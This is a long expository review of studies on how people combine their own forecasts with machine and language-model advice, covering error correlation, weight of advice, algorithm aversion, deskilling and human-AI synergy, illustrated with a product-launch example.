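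The person knows everything about how these quantities vary together except the covariance between the machine's signal and the truth. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. This assumption is realistic when advice is easy to get but outcomes are hard to observe. For example, a firm can ask for forecasts for hundreds of imaginary products and compare them with the manager's own, but it learns the true demand for a product only by launching it.

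The person can add some fraction b of the machine's signal to their own estimate. This changes the expected squared error by

b² × (variance of the machine's signal) − 2b × (covariance of the machine's signal with the person's shortfall),

where the shortfall is the truth minus the person's estimate. The first term is the cost of bringing in extra variation. The second is the benefit, which exists only if the machine's signal tends to be high when the person's estimate is too low. Byun and Wilder show that the covariance in the second term equals the machine's covariance with the truth, times the noise share of the person's signal, minus the covariance between the two errors. The noise share is the part of the signal's variance that comes from error.

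Their exact condition follows from this. Let δ be the lowest possible covariance between the machine's signal and the truth, and γ the highest possible covariance between the two errors. Adding a positive fraction of the machine's signal can be guaranteed to help only if γ < δ × noise share. The largest gain such a rule can guarantee is (δ × noise share − γ)², divided by the variance of the machine's signal.

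Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, and the manager's signal has a variance of 0.5, half of which is noise. Without the machine, the manager's expected squared error is 0.5. If the machine's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the errors can have a covariance of up to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the machine's signal has a variance of 1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Highest covariance between the errors | Guaranteed fall in squared error | Manager's error with the machine |
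|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | at most 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.04 | at most 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | at most 0.49 |
| 0.2 | none | no guarantee |

When the errors are at worst uncorrelated, the manager gets the guaranteed 0.04 by adding a fifth of the machine's signal.

The proof in the paper implies a simpler version of the condition, in which the machine's guaranteed covariance with the truth must be higher than its covariance with the manager's own signal. The manager can measure the covariance between the two signals without launching anything. In the uncorrelated case it is 0.2, so the manager needs to be confident only that the machine's covariance with the truth is above 0.2.

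If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the manager may not know whether to move towards the machine's signal or away from it. At 0.4, moving towards it helps. At 0.1, the same adjustment of a fifth raises the error from 0.5 to 0.58, whereas subtracting a tenth of the signal lowers the error to 0.49. A manager who knew the signal's reliability could therefore benefit from any signal that contains new information, even one that tends to point the wrong way.

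A guarantee of improvement is harder to get for experts. If a fifth of the manager's signal is noise, the guarantee holds with the same machine only up to an error covariance of 0.08, compared with 0.32 for a manager whose signal is four-fifths noise. Byun and Wilder conclude that when errors are positively correlated, relying on the machine mainly reflects the person's weakness, and they see this reliance as a step towards automation.

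They extend the result to investment decisions, which have the same form as the launch decision. Their rule splits the machine's signal into the part that the manager's own signal would predict and a surprise. It overrules the manager only if the surprise justifies doing so at every possible accuracy. In the uncorrelated case above, suppose good demand means above-average demand. A manager whose own evidence gives a 0.61 chance of good demand would choose the safe option. If the machine's signal is 0.5 higher than expected, the most cautious calculation gives about 0.68, so the rule is to launch. A manager at 0.66 would already launch, and the rule would not reverse that decision until the machine's signal was about 1.4 lower than expected. The rule never lowers the average payoff, as long as the assumptions about covariance are right. They also prove a version of their basic result for errors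 that don't follow a normal distribution.

### How alike human and machine errors are

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human and machine errors in two datasets. For 7,383 expert forecasts of 181 ForecastBench questions, compared with forecasts by GPT-5, the correlation was 0.963. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, compared with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini, it was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, which is the difficult case for their theory.

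The ForecastBench figure is doubtful. The experts' average squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by always answering 0.5, which is hard to believe of expert forecasters. GPT-5's error was 0.451, and it fell to 0.216 when the researchers told the model to take a contrarian position. This suggests a problem with the original forecasts or with how the researchers matched them to outcomes. The social science result looks more trustworthy.

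The researchers tried several prompts meant to make the models' errors different from people's, such as asking the model to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason differently from a human forecaster. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments, made the correlation between model and human errors negative (−0.338). That prompt also raised GPT-5-mini's squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, making its forecasts the least accurate of the machine sets. Even so, combining them with the human forecasts gave the lowest error of any combination, 0.0049, slightly below the 0.0051 for the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for people alone.

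Asking several models may not help much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research cited in the paper found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 probably comes from chance, which affects every forecaster's errors. If everyone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all have the same error of 0.7, even if 30% was the right probability.

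Spiro's models are old, but *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading newer models also make highly correlated predictions. The best combinations therefore used models that were both accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less like the others'. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a group's forecast more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has.

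People may therefore be useful partners for a machine even when they are no more accurate than it is. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The errors of three-person groups had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between two models. The model alone was 65.3% accurate and the people were 62.5% accurate. Always picking the right source would have given 78.0%, which is an upper limit because nobody can always do that. When people worked with a model's help, their errors became more like the model's. In one of the two arrangements the researchers tried, people were right on only 20.6% of the items the model got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help.

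### Adding a weaker forecast to a stronger one

A firm can also learn from past outcomes how much weight to give a model. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) study someone who already has a forecast, perhaps from a prediction market, and is deciding whether to add a language model's. They ask separately whether the model is more accurate than the existing forecast and whether combining the two is better than using the existing forecast alone.

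The second answer depends on whether the model disagrees with the usual forecast in the right direction. Suppose the firm's usual forecast is 0.7 for a group of products, and a language model gives each of them 0.5. If 70% of them meet good demand anyway, the manager learns nothing from the model's disagreement. If only 65% do, the usual forecast is too high by 0.05, a quarter of the gap between the two. Moving a quarter of the way towards the model's forecast, to 0.65, then lowers the Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025, even though the model's forecast is further from the true rate than the usual one.

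In general, let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. The Brier score improves most when the existing forecast moves a fraction −E[de]/E[d²] of the way to the model's, where E means the average over many cases. The improvement is then E[de]²/E[d²]. In the example, d is −0.2 and e averages 0.05, so the best fraction is 0.25.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with existing forecasts from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. They used four open models that were not among the strongest available and could not search for information. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. But combining the models with the existing forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, gave a score of 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the existing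 forecasts alone.

The models helped less when many people had already contributed to the forecast. Their average weight fell from 0.20 for the markets and crowds with the least participation to 0.03 for those with the most. A manager relying on a small team's estimate may therefore gain more from a language model than a trader in a busy market. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the existing forecast, but their past record was a useful guide.

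The gain also roughly halved when the models received the existing forecast before giving their own, presumably because this made the two forecasts more alike. A smaller test on 1,173 later questions found a similar improvement of 0.0023, but the confidence interval included zero. The models made their forecasts after the events had happened. The researchers chose questions dated after the models' training, but admit they can't rule out that information about the outcomes leaked.

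Learning the weights this way shows how reliable the advice is, but it requires many outcomes. The method uses the existing forecast alone until it has 150 resolved questions. A manager who launches two products a year would need 75 years to reach that number, so for such decisions the firm has to borrow weights from similar forecasts or make assumptions like those Byun and Wilder describe.

### When overruling the machine pays

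In many decisions, a person and a machine each give a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability, and the person then decides. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give exact conditions for the final decision to be more accurate than either answer alone. If the final decision always matches the two answers when they agree, this happens if and only if the person is right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer against the machine's and when they switch to the machine's. If the machine is more accurate than the person overall, the second condition follows from the first.

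These conditions are almost a matter of arithmetic, because a person can improve on the machine only by rejecting its answer. They don't explain how to get people to reject the machine's wrong answers, but a firm can use them to decide what to count. The researchers applied them to seven studies of clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors alone were right 76% of the time. The doctors kept their own answer against the AI's correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and their final decisions were right 77% of the time. In a study of bowel lesions, doctors kept their own answer correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% with the AI, which was right only 73% of the time.

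Synergy occurred in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Another possible explanation is that a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to catch. The studies can't separate these explanations, and five of them used simulated AI systems.

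The accuracy a manager needs depends on which recommendation the manager rejects. Rejecting a recommendation to launch saves 10 if demand would have been bad and gives up 6 if it would have been good, so it is worthwhile on average if the manager is right more than 37.5% of the time. Rejecting a recommendation not to launch is worthwhile only if the manager is right more than 62.5% of the time. A firm that judged its managers by the share of their overrides that were correct would therefore discourage some useful vetoes and reward some bad launches.

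### Choosing an adviser

Suppose the manager has to choose between two forecasting systems and knows how good each is. In Byun and Wilder's model, with the manager's error again at 0.5, the first system's signal has a covariance of 0.6 with the truth and 0.5 with the manager's own signal. The second has 0.4 with the truth and 0.1 with the manager's signal. Used alone, the first system has an error of 0.64 and the second 0.84. But if the manager adds the best fraction of one system's signal to their own estimate, the error falls to 0.49 with the first system and 0.41 with the second. The second system is therefore better for advising the manager, while the first is better for a firm that plans to replace the manager.

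Advice can differ from the manager's judgement without improving it. A random number generator's errors are unrelated to the manager's, but it adds nothing because its output has no covariance with the truth. Software trained to imitate the manager's past decisions will tend to repeat the manager's mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

A firm can use its own records to estimate how much a system would add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures this as how much the payoff of decisions already made could rise if the decision-maker also made the best use of a new signal. To calculate it, the firm needs the manager's original decisions, the system's forecasts and the outcomes. The manager should therefore write down an estimate before looking at the forecast. Otherwise, when the two match,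 the firm can't tell whether the manager reached the estimate independently or copied the forecast.

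## How people weigh probabilistic advice

Psychologists measure how far people take advice by comparing their estimates before and after they see it. Most people move their estimates towards the advice, though less than they should if the adviser is as accurate as they are. How far they move depends on what they believe about the adviser, how software presents the forecast, and whether they find out who was right.

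### Weight of advice

In the judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. The weight of advice is the shift the participant makes divided by the shift advised:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the manager puts the chance of good demand at 40%, sees a forecast of 70% and moves to 50%. The manager has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the forecast, giving it a weight of one third. The weight ranges from 0, if the manager ignores the forecast, to 1, if the manager adopts it.

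*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 17,296 participants, most of whom had human advisers. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The advice's actual accuracy did not separately predict how much people used it, though the researchers could rate accuracy for only about a third of the results.

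People tend to favour their own estimate over an adviser's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Another is overconfidence.

The usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which is best if the two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent. In general, the best weight on independent advice is the person's expected squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the adviser's. The table shows how much accuracy someone whose own expected squared error is 1 would lose by using a weight of 0.39.

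| Adviser's squared error | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Discounting an equally good adviser barely reduces accuracy. Accuracy falls much more when people give every adviser the same weight, however good or poor the adviser is, and they seem to do something close to this. A 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, cited in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that the weight people put on an algorithm's prediction depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own.

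The same average weight can also result from different individual behaviour. Suppose the manager's own estimate is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.8. Moving 39% of the way to the forecast gives 0.617, just below the launch threshold of 0.625, so the manager chooses the safe option. But an average weight of 0.39 could also come from 100 managers of whom 39 adopt the forecast and launch while 61 ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people often make this kind of all-or-nothing choice, though they seldom adopt advice completely. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

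Weight of advice has another weakness when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose the manager and the software both start from even odds and use separate evidence, and the manager reaches 0.6 while the software reaches 0.7. Combining the evidence correctly gives 0.78, which is higher than either estimate, so a manager who reasons perfectly would have a weight of advice of about 1.8. Researchers usually reduce such values to 1.

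Estimates of how much weight people give advice can depend heavily on the method of calculation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the fitted weights for participants making forecasts were 0.65 on a company's AI, 0.55 on a personal AI and 0.55 on a human expert, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped heavily. The standard ratio was lower, at 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, after the researchers excluded cases where the advice was close to the first estimate. When participants received advice from both AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their own forecast.

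### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For about a decade, researchers have argued over whether people trust machines less than they trust people. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done, using details from the students' applications. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

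The model's predictions were off by an average of 22 percentile points, compared with 27 for the participants' predictions. But people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing their own larger errors barely affected their confidence in themselves.

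Many people have since cited this work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model's errors chose it at least as often as they chose a person. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, described as coming from either an algorithm or other participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Predictions of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted that people would prefer human advice.

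People can give an algorithm more weight than they give a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's estimate was the average of 314 people's guesses, so a participant's own guess should have counted for almost nothing. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34, when the best weight was close to 1.

Later work suggests that the task matters as well as the adviser's record. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people preferred AI by a modest 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and resist it for therapy and job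 interviews. Demand forecasting resembles the tasks where people favour AI, but a manager who regards every launch as unique may still resist an AI forecast. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer studies, found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations and argued that resistance is changing quickly and partly reflects how researchers measure it.

In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions even slightly, and that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. This is useful to a firm whose managers ignore a good forecast, but it also means that managers can feel in control while contributing very little.

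### Learning whether to trust a conversational adviser

Language models can argue for their advice, so people might learn more about them than they would from a bare number. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the models to argue for particular answers. In the first four conversations, one model always argued for the right answer, another always argued for the wrong one, and some participants had a model that was right half the time. The fifth conversation measured how much influence the model had gained or lost.

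When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively, though Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, which fits earlier findings by Logg and colleagues and by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted the language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time.

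People in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to help them spot a bad argument. A manager who knows the market well may do better, but managers rarely get feedback as quickly as these participants did.

### How experts use a machine's probability

Experience does not necessarily help people use advice well. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals discounted all the advice heavily, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Only three of the questions were forecasts, though, and for one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened, so discounting the advice was not always a mistake.

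*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 professional radiologists examined chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The AI's probabilities improved diagnoses when they were close to 0 or 1 and worsened them when they were in the middle.

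The researchers traced this result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two sources as independent even though both drew largely on the same X-ray, an error called correlation neglect. Starting from even odds, combining two estimates of 0.7 as if they were independent gives 0.84, but if both rest on the same evidence, the probability should stay at 0.7.

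Another mistake may help explain why uncertain advice does harm. Suppose a radiologist has good reason to put the probability of a diagnosis at 0.9, and the AI reports 0.5. If the starting odds were even, the AI's figure provides no evidence either way, so the radiologist should stay at 0.9. Moving 39% of the way to the AI's figure gives 0.74, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the diagnosis. People who average probabilities in this way will lose confidence whenever the AI's advice is uncertain, even when they have information that the AI lacks.

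People may also follow financial advice only partially. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that OpenAI models had produced in 2024. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to participants' final portfolios. Four-fifths of participants revised their choices, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how much people used it.

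Although people moved only part of the way toward the advice, those who received the aggressive portfolio took on more risk than those who received the conservative one. Neither group had asked for a particular level of risk. The two groups' returns per unit of risk did not differ detectably. An employee who follows less than half of the advice may feel that the decision is their own, even though the choice of software has changed how much they could lose.

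The theory of rational inattention predicts that people will neglect some advice, which is sensible because checking it takes effort. But counting the same information twice and giving weight to uninformative advice are errors in using information that the person has already taken in.

### Agreement on conclusions or on reasons

People also choose which adviser to consult. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people choose one that agrees with them, in a study of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons that matched those values. Another recommended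 the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

For someone who puts family first, the third adviser might recommend taking the promotion because the money would help care for the children. Participants chose this adviser 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their conclusion and 8 points more often than the one that shared both their priorities and their conclusion. Random choice among three advisers would give 33%, so the preference was modest.

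The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, and no adviser was consistently the favourite. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. People may like an adviser that challenges them on their own terms but be reluctant to let it carry out a decision they might reject. The study measured which adviser people wanted, not whether its advice changed what they did. It also used the questionnaire to infer which conclusion each person would favour, and people may not actually choose that conclusion.

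An adviser could share the manager's reasons by also giving the most weight to protecting the brand. If it still recommends a launch, the manager has an argument to examine. The firm will learn much less from software it picks because the recommendations usually match the manager's decisions.

### Probabilities, sets of options and adjusted advice

The way software presents a forecast affects what the manager can do with it. If it shows only "launch", the manager can't tell a probability of 0.64 from one of 0.95, and so can't tell which recommendation a small piece of bad news should overturn. If it shows the probability, the manager can combine it with other evidence, and if it also shows a range, the manager can see whether the range includes the launch threshold of 0.625.

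Showing people a model's confidence helps them decide when to rely on it, but may not improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict from personal details whether someone had a high income. Participants who saw the model's confidence trusted it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final predictions were no more accurate, and the researchers suggest that people need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the model's errors.

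Another design limits what the person can choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built a game in which players fight a spreading wildfire by choosing which burning square to deal with next. An AI scores each possible action, and the player may choose only among those that score close enough to the best one. Suppose four actions score 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. With a margin of 0.2, the player chooses between the first two. With a margin of 1 the player has a free choice, and with a margin of 0 the AI in effect decides. (The real system also adds a small random boost to the scores of the lower-ranked actions.)

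In a study with 1,600 participants, people using a system that removed the options an AI rated weakest did about 30% better than people playing alone, and slightly better than the AI. They did not have to judge when to trust the AI. But the designers had to watch many people play to find how far to restrict the choices, and a firm that launches two products a year makes too few decisions for that. Restricting choices is also risky under deep uncertainty, because the software may remove the right option when its data contain nothing similar.

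Software could instead point out the facts that matter most and leave the estimate to the person. For example, it might tell a manager that a product's return rate is unusually high and that a rival has just closed a factory. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyses this idea mathematically. A reader might take the highlighted facts at face value, or might also infer from the selection that everything left out was ordinary. Highlighting that is ideal for the second kind of reader can work very badly for the first, so the paper recommends designing for readers who take the facts at face value. In a simulation using about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts,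 because some facts mislead a reader who combines them imperfectly. The simulated readers were mathematical models, so researchers still need to test the approach on people.

Designers can also account for people following advice only part of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024) call this adherence-aware recommendation in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. They show that advice that would be best if people always followed it can be worse than no advice when they follow only some of it.

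Suppose the chance of good demand is 0.7, and the firm could recover 8 from a failed launch by withdrawing the product quickly. Launching, then withdrawing if early sales are bad, is worth 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.6. Running the regional trial first is worth 13.2 after its cost. The software should recommend launching if managers will follow its advice to withdraw. But if they follow it only half the time, because they have become attached to the product, launching is worth 12.4 and the software should recommend the trial.

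Software could also exaggerate its forecasts to make up for discounting. If a manager's own estimate is 0.5 and they move only 39% of the way towards any advice, the software would have to forecast 0.88 to bring them to 0.65. This is much harder to justify than recommending a different plan, because the forecast is no longer calibrated and a manager who takes it literally will be badly misled. No single exaggeration would suit everyone, because people vary too much in how they use advice, and they would probably discount the software further once they noticed the exaggeration.

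### Forecasts that make the future look settled

In firms and public bodies, the person who reads a forecast often has to present it to others. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) studies two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which it calls Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation tool that predicts how policies will affect housing, jobs, land prices and traffic over about 20 years. It produces results for individual plots of land, and its output looks equally polished whether a scenario is reliable or highly speculative.

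According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), Ocean's planners stressed that their data were detailed and their methods sophisticated, presented the results in 3D graphics, and talked about what "will happen". Members of the public became so absorbed in the simulated future that they saw little need for experts to interpret it, and the planners lost influence over the decisions. Mountain's planners limited the detail, used ordinary charts, and discussed what people wanted separately from the modelling. Their audiences continued to treat the results as one possible future and to rely on the planners to help them understand it.

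Leonardi and Leavell use the term "artificial certainty" for the false impression that such forecasts create. They distinguish between a representation *of* the future, which people take as a description of what will happen, and a representation *for* the future, which helps them think about what to do. The second is close to how analysts use simulations in robust decision making.

The study draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, so it explains in detail how the planners' choices affected their audiences. But it compares only two organisations, which may have differed in other ways that influenced the result. By preserving uncertainty, the planners also preserved their own importance. Mountain limited the public's part in the modelling, and residents might reasonably have wanted to see the detailed predictions for their own streets. An honest presentation could include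 those predictions along with several simulated outcomes for the same plot, so that people can see how uncertain the predictions are.

A manager presenting a product launch to the board can show a film of customers using the product in 2030 or state a 70% chance that demand will be good. The film contains no more information about demand than the probability does, and it leaves out the 30% chance that demand will be bad.

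### Loss of skill and the move to checking

Most experiments on advice last less than an hour, so they can't show what happens to people who use a machine for months. A 2025 study of colonoscopies provides some evidence. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, examined 1,443 procedures that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

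The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. It also doesn't show whether the doctors lost an ability or simply paid less attention when the software was off. Either would matter to a hospital whose system failed, or to a patient at a centre without one.

Working with language models may change skills differently. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used such tools at work and collected 936 examples. Respondents said they spent less effort on gathering information and producing answers, and more on verifying the AI's output and fitting it to their needs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey recorded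 people's own accounts at a single time, so it doesn't establish that the tools caused the change.

Checking estimates gives people less practice in forming a judgement than making them does. Suppose the manager's software predicts demand correctly 95% of the time. With two launches a year, the manager would see an error about once every ten years, which is too rarely to learn what an error looks like.

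Having managers commit to an estimate before they see the forecast would show the firm what they add and keep them in practice. This takes time and may not be enough to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI throughout the later period, and their detection rate in those procedures fell anyway.

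## How people and AI perform together

Most experiments on advice compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't. A firm that could leave the decision to the machine also needs to know whether a person with the machine's help does better than the machine alone. Psychologists made that comparison decades before modern AI, using formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

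In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. A clinician can study the case and form an opinion, or somebody can put a few facts about it into a formula based on past results. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both to predict outcomes such as who would do well in training, break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula was roughly as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

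Later reviews covered many more studies and reached a similar conclusion. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview.

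In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, experienced clinicians diagnosed progressive brain disease more accurately when they saw a formula's answer, but the formula alone was more accurate still. Using intelligence test results, the formula was right in 83% of new cases. The clinicians were right in 58% when they had only the test results, and in 75% when they also saw the formula's answer.

### Measuring augmentation and synergy

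*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI against people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested all three. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they gave 370 results in all.

The researchers used Hedges' g to combine results measured in different units. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, with a small correction for small samples. If managers working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and managers with software average 66.4, g is 0.64. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average manager with software does better than about 74% of those without it.

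In the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In the managers' example, a gap of 0.23 would occur if the software alone averaged 68.7.

The average loss combines two groups of experiments with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Yet people improved most with AI, by 0.74 over working alone, in the experiments where the AI was better than they were. An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone can therefore make a tool look successful when the firm would have done better using the AI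 without the person.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against combinations. Suppose people alone, AI alone and the pair are all equally good, but chance shifts each measured average by around 0.2 standard deviations. The higher of the first two averages is then whichever was luckier, so the pair will appear to lose by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. This bias could account for part of the overall loss of 0.23, but it cannot explain a loss of 0.54, because it is small when one side is clearly ahead.

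### Fake hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one study, in which people decided whether hotel reviews were real or fake and identified birds in photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate at detecting fake reviews and identifying birds, but it helped produce synergy only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI over themselves. People who can hardly recognise a fake review would therefore also struggle to judge whether the AI's recommendation is right.

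In the original study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), the AI was a mock-up with a fixed number of errors. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones, or 22 of 30 overall (73%), though the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. The difficult birds were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers, and the difficult reviews were either very short or full of exclamation marks. The 69% and 90% in the table come from participants who also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's error rate on similar items.

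In the bird task, a participant could sensibly copy the AI on the 20 ordinary photographs and look closely at the ten that carried a note. Getting 81% of those ten right would give a total of 27.1 out of 30, or 90%. Participants probably weren't so methodical, but the notes did matter. People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI.

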